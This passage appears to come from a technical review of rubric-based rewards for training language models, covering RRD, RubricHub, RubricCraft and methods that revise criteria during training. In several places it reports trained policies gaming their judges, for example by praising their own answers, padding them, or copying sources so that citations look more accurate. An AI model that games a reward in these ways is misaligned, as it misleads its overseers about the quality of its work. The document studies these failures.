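Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a bound on how often the rubric picks the worse of two responses. Each criterion votes +1 for one response or −1 for the other. Its edge, μ, is how much more often it votes for the better response than for the worse one. A criterion that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% has an edge of 0.2. If w holds the weights and Σ the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors, then

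chance of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

A rubric should therefore maximize the ratio (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw). The numerator grows when the rubric gains useful criteria, and the denominator grows when criteria make the same mistakes.

Suppose there are three criteria, each with an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. With equal weights, the ratio is

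(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² / (3 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 4.6 = 0.078

The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but calculating them requires the edges, which in turn require labels showing which response is better. RRD instead uses "whitened" weights, Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a vector of ones, which require only the correlations. The last column gives the rubric's accuracy if the combined error follows a normal distribution.

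| Weights | Criteria 1 and 2 | Criterion 3 | Ratio | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.078 | 61.0% |
| Whitened | 0.75 | 1 | 0.083 | 61.3% |
| Best possible | 0.56 | 1 | 0.084 | 61.4% |

Whitening achieves most of the possible improvement, but that improvement is small. The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With equal weights, it only places the error rate below 96%, while guessing would give 50%. Bringing the bound below 50% would take 35 independent criteria, each with an edge of 0.2. If every pair of criteria had a correlation of just 0.1, adding more criteria could never bring the bound below 82%.

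Whitening can also backfire, because it gives an independent criterion more weight even if its verdicts are random. If the third criterion had an edge of zero, the ratio would be 0.035 with equal weights and 0.030 with whitened ones. Whitened weights also don't reflect importance, so a criterion about emergency advice could count for less than one about a minor formatting point. Estimating the correlations among 20 criteria well enough to invert the matrix takes at least 20 responses, more than the eight that RRD uses to write the rubric.

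### Where RRD's accuracy comes from

Shen and colleagues tested RRD on 350 JudgeBench pairs, in which GPT-4o wrote both responses, and on PPE, a collection of 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The same model both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
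| Rubric from the prompt only | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Rubric from prompt and responses | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

Both judges do worse with a prompt-only rubric than with no rubric. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the full method is 30.4 points more accurate than the prompt-only rubric, but 23.9 of those points come from showing the model sample responses. Splitting and filtering add 3.2 points, and whitening adds 3.3. With only 350 pairs, the last two gains could partly be chance. PPE is much larger, and there RRD with equal weights beats the response-based rubric by 6.5 points, which is better evidence that splitting and filtering help.

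The choice of sample responses also has a large effect on accuracy. RRD scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when all the samples came from GPT-4o and 72.4% when they all came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. JudgeBench consists of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, so a stronger model's responses may partly serve as an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave their rubric writer a reference answer. A developer whose best available model also writes the rubric can probably expect a gain closer to the 6.7 points that RRD achieved with GPT-4o's own samples.

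The stopping rule gives a smaller advantage. Shen and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rejections on JudgeBench and used 15, which had the highest accuracy there.

One of their examples shows how splitting can go wrong. A user asks for a sales email about website speed, "as short as possible". The first rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30 criteria and no word limit. One criterion still rewards concise language, but others reward statistics, case studies, a metaphor, technical details and a description of the process. Two criteria reward mentioning search rankings, even though the filter should remove duplicates. An email that met most of these criteria would be much longer than the user wanted.

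### When the stronger model isn't better

The first filter in RRD relies on GPT-4o's responses being better than Llama3-8B's. They usually are, but a criterion can favour the weaker model for a good reason. If Llama's emails were shorter, for example, the filter could discard a criterion that enforces the user's word limit. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer caution, brevity, an admission of uncertainty or a refusal. They recommend turning the filter off for such qualities or checking it against several strong models.

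Tkachenko and colleagues adapted this filter for Rubricon. They judge five responses from the strong model and three from the weak model, three times each, and remove a criterion only if the weak model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than the strong model's. This makes the filter less sensitive to a single wrong verdict, but it still relies on the same assumption.

RubricBench is a hard test for RRD because in many of its pairs the worse response looks more impressive. When Sun and colleagues reproduced RRD there with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it reached 57.6%, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for human rubrics. RRD was 10.6 points better than the judge's own rubrics on chat but 7.6 points worse on science and 5.2 worse on code. Differences in the reproduction may explain why RRD performed worse than in the original paper, but the result suggests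 that splitting criteria doesn't reliably find the ones people care about.

Sun and colleagues' method does much better, at 82.8%. It learns from about 36,600 labelled preference pairs. A model writes criteria that explain why one response beat the other and adds them to a bank shared by all prompts. A small network learns which criteria suit which prompts, and the bank grows with new criteria for pairs the system still gets wrong or only just gets right. For a new prompt, the system chooses six criteria before seeing the responses. *OpenRubrics* also learns from preference pairs but reached only 58% on RubricBench with a different judge, so labels alone don't explain the result. The focus on hard pairs may explain the difference, though Sun and colleagues' judge also compares the two responses directly on each criterion.

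*From Structure to Validity* (2026) compares recursive splitting with writing a single list of criteria, using the same generator on 1,500 prompts. It concludes that splitting recovers detailed criteria that a single list may miss. To account for the extra model calls that splitting requires, it also generates several single lists, but averages their results. Averaging gives the single lists no benefit from the extra calls, so pooling their criteria would have been a fairer test.

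### RRD as a training reward

Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 real user prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. RRD raised Qwen's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for the older rubric methods.

These percentages can't be compared, because each policy's reward came from its own set of rubrics. A stricter rubric gives a lower starting score and leaves more room for improvement. A rise from 0.20 to 0.52 is a gain of 160%, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.72 is a gain of only 20%, but we can't tell from these gains which policy writes better responses.

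External benchmarks give a fairer comparison. BiGGen Bench tests general abilities such as planning and reasoning.

| Reward | Qwen, BiGGen | Qwen, HealthBench-Hard | Llama, BiGGen | Llama, HealthBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Rubric from prompt and responses | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
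| *Chasing the Tail* | 78.6 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 47.5 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD has the highest score in every column, and its lead over *Chasing the Tail* ranges from 1.8 to 4.2 points. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than a reader would expect from the 160% figure. The HealthBench scores are only comparable within this table. Tyagi and colleagues reported 28.0 for an untrained Qwen3-4B on difficult HealthBench prompts, about half the figure here, so the two papers must have scored the responses differently. As with *RuACT*, both benchmarks score responses with criteria, so confirming the gain would require a comparison that doesn't use rubrics.

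### RubricHub: from coarse to fine criteria

Li and colleagues combined several of these ideas to build RubricHub, which contains about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. The construction has three stages:

1. A model writes a rubric from the prompt, a reference response and a set of principles for good criteria.
2. The system pools rubrics from different models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and merges them to reduce any one model's blind spots.
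3. A model compares two high-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes a response exceptional. For a programming task, "Is the code correct?" might lead to a criterion about handling unusual inputs efficiently.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical rubrics from each stage. LLMEval-Med is a clinical benchmark.

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written directly by GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
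| + reference response and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| + criteria from strong responses | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Comparing strong responses added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med. In another test, Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts but replaced the rubrics with ones from this process, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Some of that increase probably comes from using newer models to write the rubrics.

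High scores from these rubrics do not always mean better answers. After an extra stage of fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter policy reached 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. But both Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used RubricHub's medical rubrics in the experiments where higher rubric scores accompanied worse answers. Li and colleagues found that adding penalties for bad behaviour lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria, so they left the penalties out. Leaving them out may have contributed to the long, error-filled answers in the later experiments.

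### RubricCraft: criteria from diverging solutions

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria in the differences between independent attempts at a task. In the paper's example, a user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. The rubric checks that the column exists, that its totals are right, and that the other sheets are unmodified. One attempt uses formulas, while another pastes the same numbers as fixed values, so its totals won't update if the data changes. Both get full marks because no criterion covers this difference. A third attempt restyles a heading on another sheet, and the rubric doesn't make clear whether that counts as a modification.

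RubricCraft grades the attempts and requires evidence for each verdict. A model then looks for differences that no criterion covers, criteria that fail valid solutions, and criteria that are too vague to check. Another model repairs the rubric, and the system tests it again.

Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the resulting rubrics with prompt-only rubrics from the same model on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. An output is wrong here if fewer than 80% of its target cells are correct.

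| Grading error | RubricCraft | Prompt only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes a wrong output | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Fails an output that the benchmark accepts | 0% | 2.6% |
| Ties or reverses two outputs of different accuracy | 34.1% | 53.9% |

These gains don't come from comparing solutions, because RubricCraft used only one attempt per task for this test. Its generator was also given the changes that the benchmark's reference solution had made to the original workbook. The rubrics were about as good before repair as after. They passed 32.7% of one model's wrong outputs before repair and 32.1% after.

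A second version did compare attempts from three models, with mixed results. For the 29 rubrics it changed, coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. But the share of wrong outputs that passed also rose, to 40.6%. Part of that increase is misleading because some reference solutions were wrong. AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs and rated 11 as improvements, 4 as harmful and 4 as neutral. They also found errors in 11 of the reference solutions.

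One kind of harmful repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The other methods that compare responses have the same weakness, because comparing samples doesn't reveal a mistake they all share or a quality they all lack.

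## Changing the criteria while the model trains

A rubric written before training can become less useful as the policy changes. The policy may learn to meet some criteria so reliably that they no longer distinguish between its responses, and it may develop faults that the rubric does not cover.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of separation by comparing responses from before training with responses after 120 steps on fixed rubrics. When a judge scored them with pass/fail checklists, the share of groups in which every response received the same score rose from 19% to 53%. With continuous ratings, the share fell from 50% to 34%, so how quickly a rubric stops separating responses depends partly on the scoring format. The decline is also not inevitable, since the share of inactive criteria in *RuACT*'s medical run stayed close to 60% throughout.

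Faults that first appear during training are hard to anticipate. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that learned to praise themselves with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge. It also gives the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

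### The basic loop

Methods that update the criteria during training mostly follow these steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A language model, the generator, compares the responses and looks for differences in quality that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. The generator turns those differences into new criteria.
4. The system removes duplicates and other unwanted criteria.
5. The judge scores the same responses with the revised rubric.
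6. The training algorithm calculates advantages from these scores and updates the policy.

OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues) and *DR Tulu* look for new criteria at every training step. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, wait until a criterion stops separating the responses. EvoRS reviews the whole reward calculation every five steps. RACE instead trains the criteria generator (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*).

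| Method | What the generator works from | What happens to existing criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OnlineRubrics | Pairs of responses from the current policy and an earlier one | The original criteria all stay |
| DR Tulu | The whole response group, with its search records | The original criteria stay; later ones stay only if scores on them vary |
| RARE | The whole response group | Up to three saturated criteria are replaced |
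| EvoRS | Recent responses and a record of how they were scored | Criteria, scoring and aggregation can all change |
| RACE | The prompt alone, after training on pairs that earlier rubrics separated poorly | The generator writes a new rubric each time |

### Eliciting criteria from pairs

OnlineRubrics starts from a human-written rubric. At each step, a generator (o3-mini) compares eight pairs of responses. One response in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other comes from either the untrained policy or the previous step's policy. After removing duplicates, the generator adds about eight criteria to the rubric.

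Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts and, separately, on expert science and mathematics prompts. The last column below comes from the expert runs. AlpacaEval compares the policy's answers with a reference model's.

| Training reward | Human rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate, length-controlled | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
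| Human rubric, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| + the same general criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| + criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| + criteria from pairs (untrained policy) | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| + criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

The largest gain, from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval, is mostly due to response length. After a correction for length, the two pairwise versions score 2.4 and 3.5 points higher than the fixed rubric, and the fixed rubric no longer improves on the untrained model.

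These results don't depend on the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the rubric test using only the human criteria, and GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. But the gains on those two tests are only about two points. Comparing pairs raised the rubric score by at most 0.3 points over reading single responses, although it helped more on the other tests.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and missing criteria, then

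error in the update ≤ √(average squared size of the gradient of a response's log-probability) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Finding criteria that account for half of the missing weight therefore halves the maximum error. But the bound assumes that every listed criterion belongs in the true reward, so it doesn't include the error that a useless new criterion adds.

New criteria don't necessarily stop a policy from padding its answers, either, as Ryu and colleagues' medical comparison showed.

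### Evolving criteria for research answers

Rubrics for *DR Tulu*'s research agent need facts that the rubric generator may lack. Before training, the system searches the web for each question and gives the results to the generator, which writes the original criteria. During training, the generator also receives the results of the policy's own searches.

It then adds positive criteria for useful findings and negative ones for bad habits. For example, a negative criterion can penalize an agent for copying passages from its sources word for word, which can make its citations look more accurate. After each round of scoring, the system drops any added criterion on which all the responses score the same. Of the rest, it keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation, up to a fixed limit.

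The evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with the original search-based criteria alone, and the gap widened during training. The benchmarks use their own rubrics and different judges from training. The method doesn't need a particularly strong generator. With Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge, 1,000 training steps raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

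Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores is risky, because scores also vary when the judge is guessing. Two later papers adapted *DR Tulu*'s method to creative tasks. In Tian and colleagues' tests on video scripts, a model trained this way scored 1.6 points below one trained with a fixed rubric. In Li, Chen and colleagues' tests on roleplay, the trained model scored 1.3 points below the untrained one. Both papers promote competing methods. Also, neither task depends much on looking up facts, and *DR Tulu*'s criteria probably help most on tasks that do.

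### Replacing only saturated criteria

RARE changes less of the rubric at a time. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to turn short creative requests into full video scripts, with eight scripts per request. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, gives each script a whole-number score on each criterion. The generator, GPT-5.4, can replace a criterion only if all eight scripts get the maximum score on it. RARE keeps criteria that every script fails, because they may describe something the policy still needs to learn.

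The new criterion has the same maximum score as the old one, and the judge applies it to the same eight scripts before the policy update. In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its events. One script got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

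Tian and colleagues compared replacement criteria that penalize observed flaws with ones that reward desired qualities. The scores are averages over four training runs and three types of video.

| Reward | Script quality (0–100) |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric shared by all requests of one video type | 72.8 |
| RARE, rewarding desired qualities | 74.0 |
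| RARE, both kinds of replacement | 74.6 |
| RARE, penalizing observed flaws | 75.8 |

Penalizing flaws gained 3.8 points over a fixed rubric for each request and 3.0 points over the better fixed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that model-written rubrics tend to reward additions and contain little about errors, which may be why penalizing flaws works best.

GPT-5.4 assigned these quality scores using 12 fixed measures. It had also written the training rubrics, so its scores may have been biased towards the qualities those rubrics rewarded. Evaluators who took no part in training provide stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred RARE's scripts to those from the fixed-rubric policy for all three types of video. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method produced each one. They preferred RARE in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13, and the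 other nine were ties or had no majority. Gains on other tasks were smaller, from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5 on BiGGen Bench and from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on WritingBench.

The replacement criteria separated the original eight scripts in 78% of 3,336 updates. On new scripts, their advantage over the old criteria was much smaller. At the end of the first pass through the data, at least one of eight new scripts lost points in 53% of cases under the new criteria and 44% under the old ones. By the end of training, the figures were 43% and 34%. Many of the old criteria were therefore still useful. Eight full scores in one group can be partly luck, so RARE sometimes replaces a criterion that the policy hasn't mastered.

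### Changing the scoring as well

A new criterion may have little effect if the scoring method stays the same. Suppose a response invents a statistic but scores 0.9 on each of nine criteria. If it scores 0 on a tenth criterion that forbids invented statistics, its average falls only to 0.81. Subtracting 0.5 from the original average would instead lower the reward to 0.4.

EvoRS can make both kinds of change. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and how they were scored, and tries to identify what is wrong with the reward. It then proposes several revisions, which can change the criteria, the scoring method (such as ratings, checklists or deductions), or how the scores are combined.

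The system recalculates the rewards of the same recent responses under each proposed change to the criteria. It adopts the change that best corrects the problem while preserving the rewards of sound responses and the reward differences within each group of responses. If no proposal is an improvement, the criteria stay the same.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The scores below are averages across three judges not used in training: GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

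| Reward | Writing | Roleplay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed prompt-specific rubrics | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final reward system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

EvoRS beat fixed rubrics by only half a point on writing, but by 5.7 points on roleplay. When only the criteria could change, the roleplay gain shrank by 4.5 points. Using the final reward system from the start also did badly, which suggests that a reward suited to the trained policy may not suit the untrained one. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the policy and the same training judge, EvoRS still beat fixed rubrics by 4.3 points on roleplay, but its gain over the untrained model fell from 4.8 points to 1.8.

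A separate check for signs of reward hacking flagged 6.5% of EvoRS's writing responses, compared with 7.7% before training and 14.7% with fixed prompt-specific rubrics.

### Training the policy and the rubric writer together

Instead of using an outside generator, a developer can train one model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between the two tasks in phases of fixed length. In October 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues reproduced this method with Qwen3-8B and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge, then examined the rubrics and rewards for 100 fixed prompts:

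| Measure | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with identical rewards | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| Rubrics in a valid format | 70% | 87% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| Criteria that are only short labels | 9% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Rubrics with redundant criteria | 28% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 23% |

Chen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that better rubrics don't necessarily give more informative rewards. The table only partly supports this. Between steps 200 and 1,000, more rubrics had a valid format and fewer were redundant, but the share of short labels rose. These measures also describe a rubric's form, not whether it contains the right criteria. As ties rose from 29% to 44%, the share of valid rubrics fell from 95% to 82%, so malformed rubrics may have caused some of the ties. *EvoLM* reports that a reward for correct formatting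 kept 99% of its rubrics valid.

When a group's rewards are nearly equal, RACE checks whether the responses are also nearly the same. If they are, it skips the group. If they differ in wording or meaning, it attributes the tie to the rubric, leaves the group out of the policy update and saves its highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

When high, nearly equal rewards persist across many groups, RACE stops training the policy and trains the rubric writer on the saved pairs. It returns to the policy when the rubric writer stops improving. The reward for a new rubric is

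rubric reward = (new score gap between the two responses) / (old score gap, or 0.05 if larger)

with limits of −1 and 1. If the old rubric gave the responses 0.90 and 0.80, a new rubric that gives them 0.85 and 0.80 earns 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5. Reversing their order makes the reward negative.

A weakness of this approach is that the old rubric decides which response should win, even though the system has just judged that rubric inadequate. If the two responses had equal scores, the choice is arbitrary. Ties were probably uncommon, since only about 5% of the old gaps were below 0.025, but even a clear gap can favor the worse response.

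After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for *EvoLM* and 71.1 for the best method with fixed rubrics. These benchmarks have reference answers or code tests, so measuring the gain doesn't rely on the training judge. But developers most need rubrics for open-ended tasks, which these benchmarks don't cover. The gain also depends on the settings, since the average fell to 71.4 with shorter target lengths for the two phases.

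In 24.5% of groups during RACE's training, all responses still received the same reward, and this rate didn't rise over time. It isn't directly comparable with the 44% above, because it comes from 32,653 training groups instead of 100 fixed prompts. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8, so most ties came from rubrics that were too easy for the policy or a judge that was too lenient.

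### When rewards from different steps aren't comparable

If the average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after a developer revises the rubric, the policy may have become worse or the rubric may have become stricter, so the developer can't measure progress from the reward curve. The revision doesn't distort the advantages within a group, because the judge scores every response in the group with the same rubric.

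The simplest answer is to track progress with a fixed measure. Rezaei and colleagues used the original human rubrics on separate prompts, and Tian and colleagues used their 12 unchanging measures. *EvoRubric* (2026) tracks the policy's score on its original criteria as new ones are added. It also reports a HealthBench score of 44.6 when training adds criteria to the initial expert rubrics, compared with 41.8 when those rubrics stay fixed.

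Other systems limit how often or how far the reward can change. Fan and Yoon keep the rubric fixed within each stage of training. Between stages, they shift weight towards groups of criteria that the policy often fails, and they clarify vague wording without changing the core meaning. EvoRS also keeps its reward fixed between revisions.

Even with fixed criteria, a reward curve can mislead if its scores come from the training judge. *DR Tulu* reports that the run with the highest training reward didn't necessarily do best on outside benchmarks, and suggests that some policies may have learned the training judge's particular preferences.

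### Losing the original requirements

Replacing a criterion can also remove a requirement that still matters. In the earlier fever example, all four responses at one point passed the criteria on emergency care, the child's age and plain language, and none advised giving fluids. RARE could replace those three criteria because every response passed them. If one of the replacements were "doesn't bury the emergency advice", a later response with no emergency advice might get full marks, because it contains no advice to bury.

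Tian and colleagues tested whether the policy forgot old criteria by scoring new scripts on 1,210 criteria that had been replaced. The share of scripts that fully met the old criteria was 87% after the first pass through the data and 90% at the end of training. The policy mostly kept what it had learned, but it could have lost a rare but essential requirement without much change in these averages.

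*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, offers a safer approach. Its system deactivates a criterion that is no longer useful and reactivates it if the failure it targets returns. This would suit RARE, since many of the criteria it replaced could still tell new scripts apart.

OnlineRubrics and *DR Tulu* avoid the problem by keeping all the original criteria, but new criteria can still reduce the original ones' share of the total weight. In the four-criterion fever rubric, emergency care has a weight of 5 out of 10. If the generator added eight criteria with weight 2 each, the total would rise to 26, and emergency care's share would fall from 50% to 19%.

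### Differences that don't matter

A generator that has to find a difference between two good responses may choose a trivial one. Rezaei and colleagues instruct their generator to look for differences that distinguish helpful responses from those gaming the system, and to return an empty list if it finds nothing worth adding. *DR Tulu*'s filter and RACE's rubric reward check whether a criterion separates responses, but not whether the difference matters. RARE relies on its generator to choose meaningful differences.

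EvoRS has the most direct check, because it tests each proposal on examples of the problem that proposal is meant to fix. Removing the option to reject every proposal lowered the roleplay score by 1.8 points. However, a model determines what counts as a problem, so the check can't correct a mistaken diagnosis.

### Extra model calls

For each prompt, OnlineRubrics needs eight responses from the earlier policy, eight comparisons and a call to remove duplicates. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that OnlineRubrics also relies on a strong outside model at every step. *DR Tulu* caps the number of added criteria to limit the amount of judging. EvoRS runs diagnosis and testing only every five steps.

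RARE adds much less overhead, because it calls the generator only when a criterion saturates and scores all the replacements for a group in one request. It made 7.8% more judge and generator calls in total than training with fixed rubrics.

RACE needs 512 judge evaluations for a policy update and 1,024 for a rubric update, because the judge has to score two saved responses with every candidate rubric. A run with 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates therefore takes about 461,000 evaluations, 80% more than the policy updates alone. Its judge is small, so each evaluation takes little compute, but a developer who needed a stronger judge to avoid false credit would use much more compute for the same number of evaluations.
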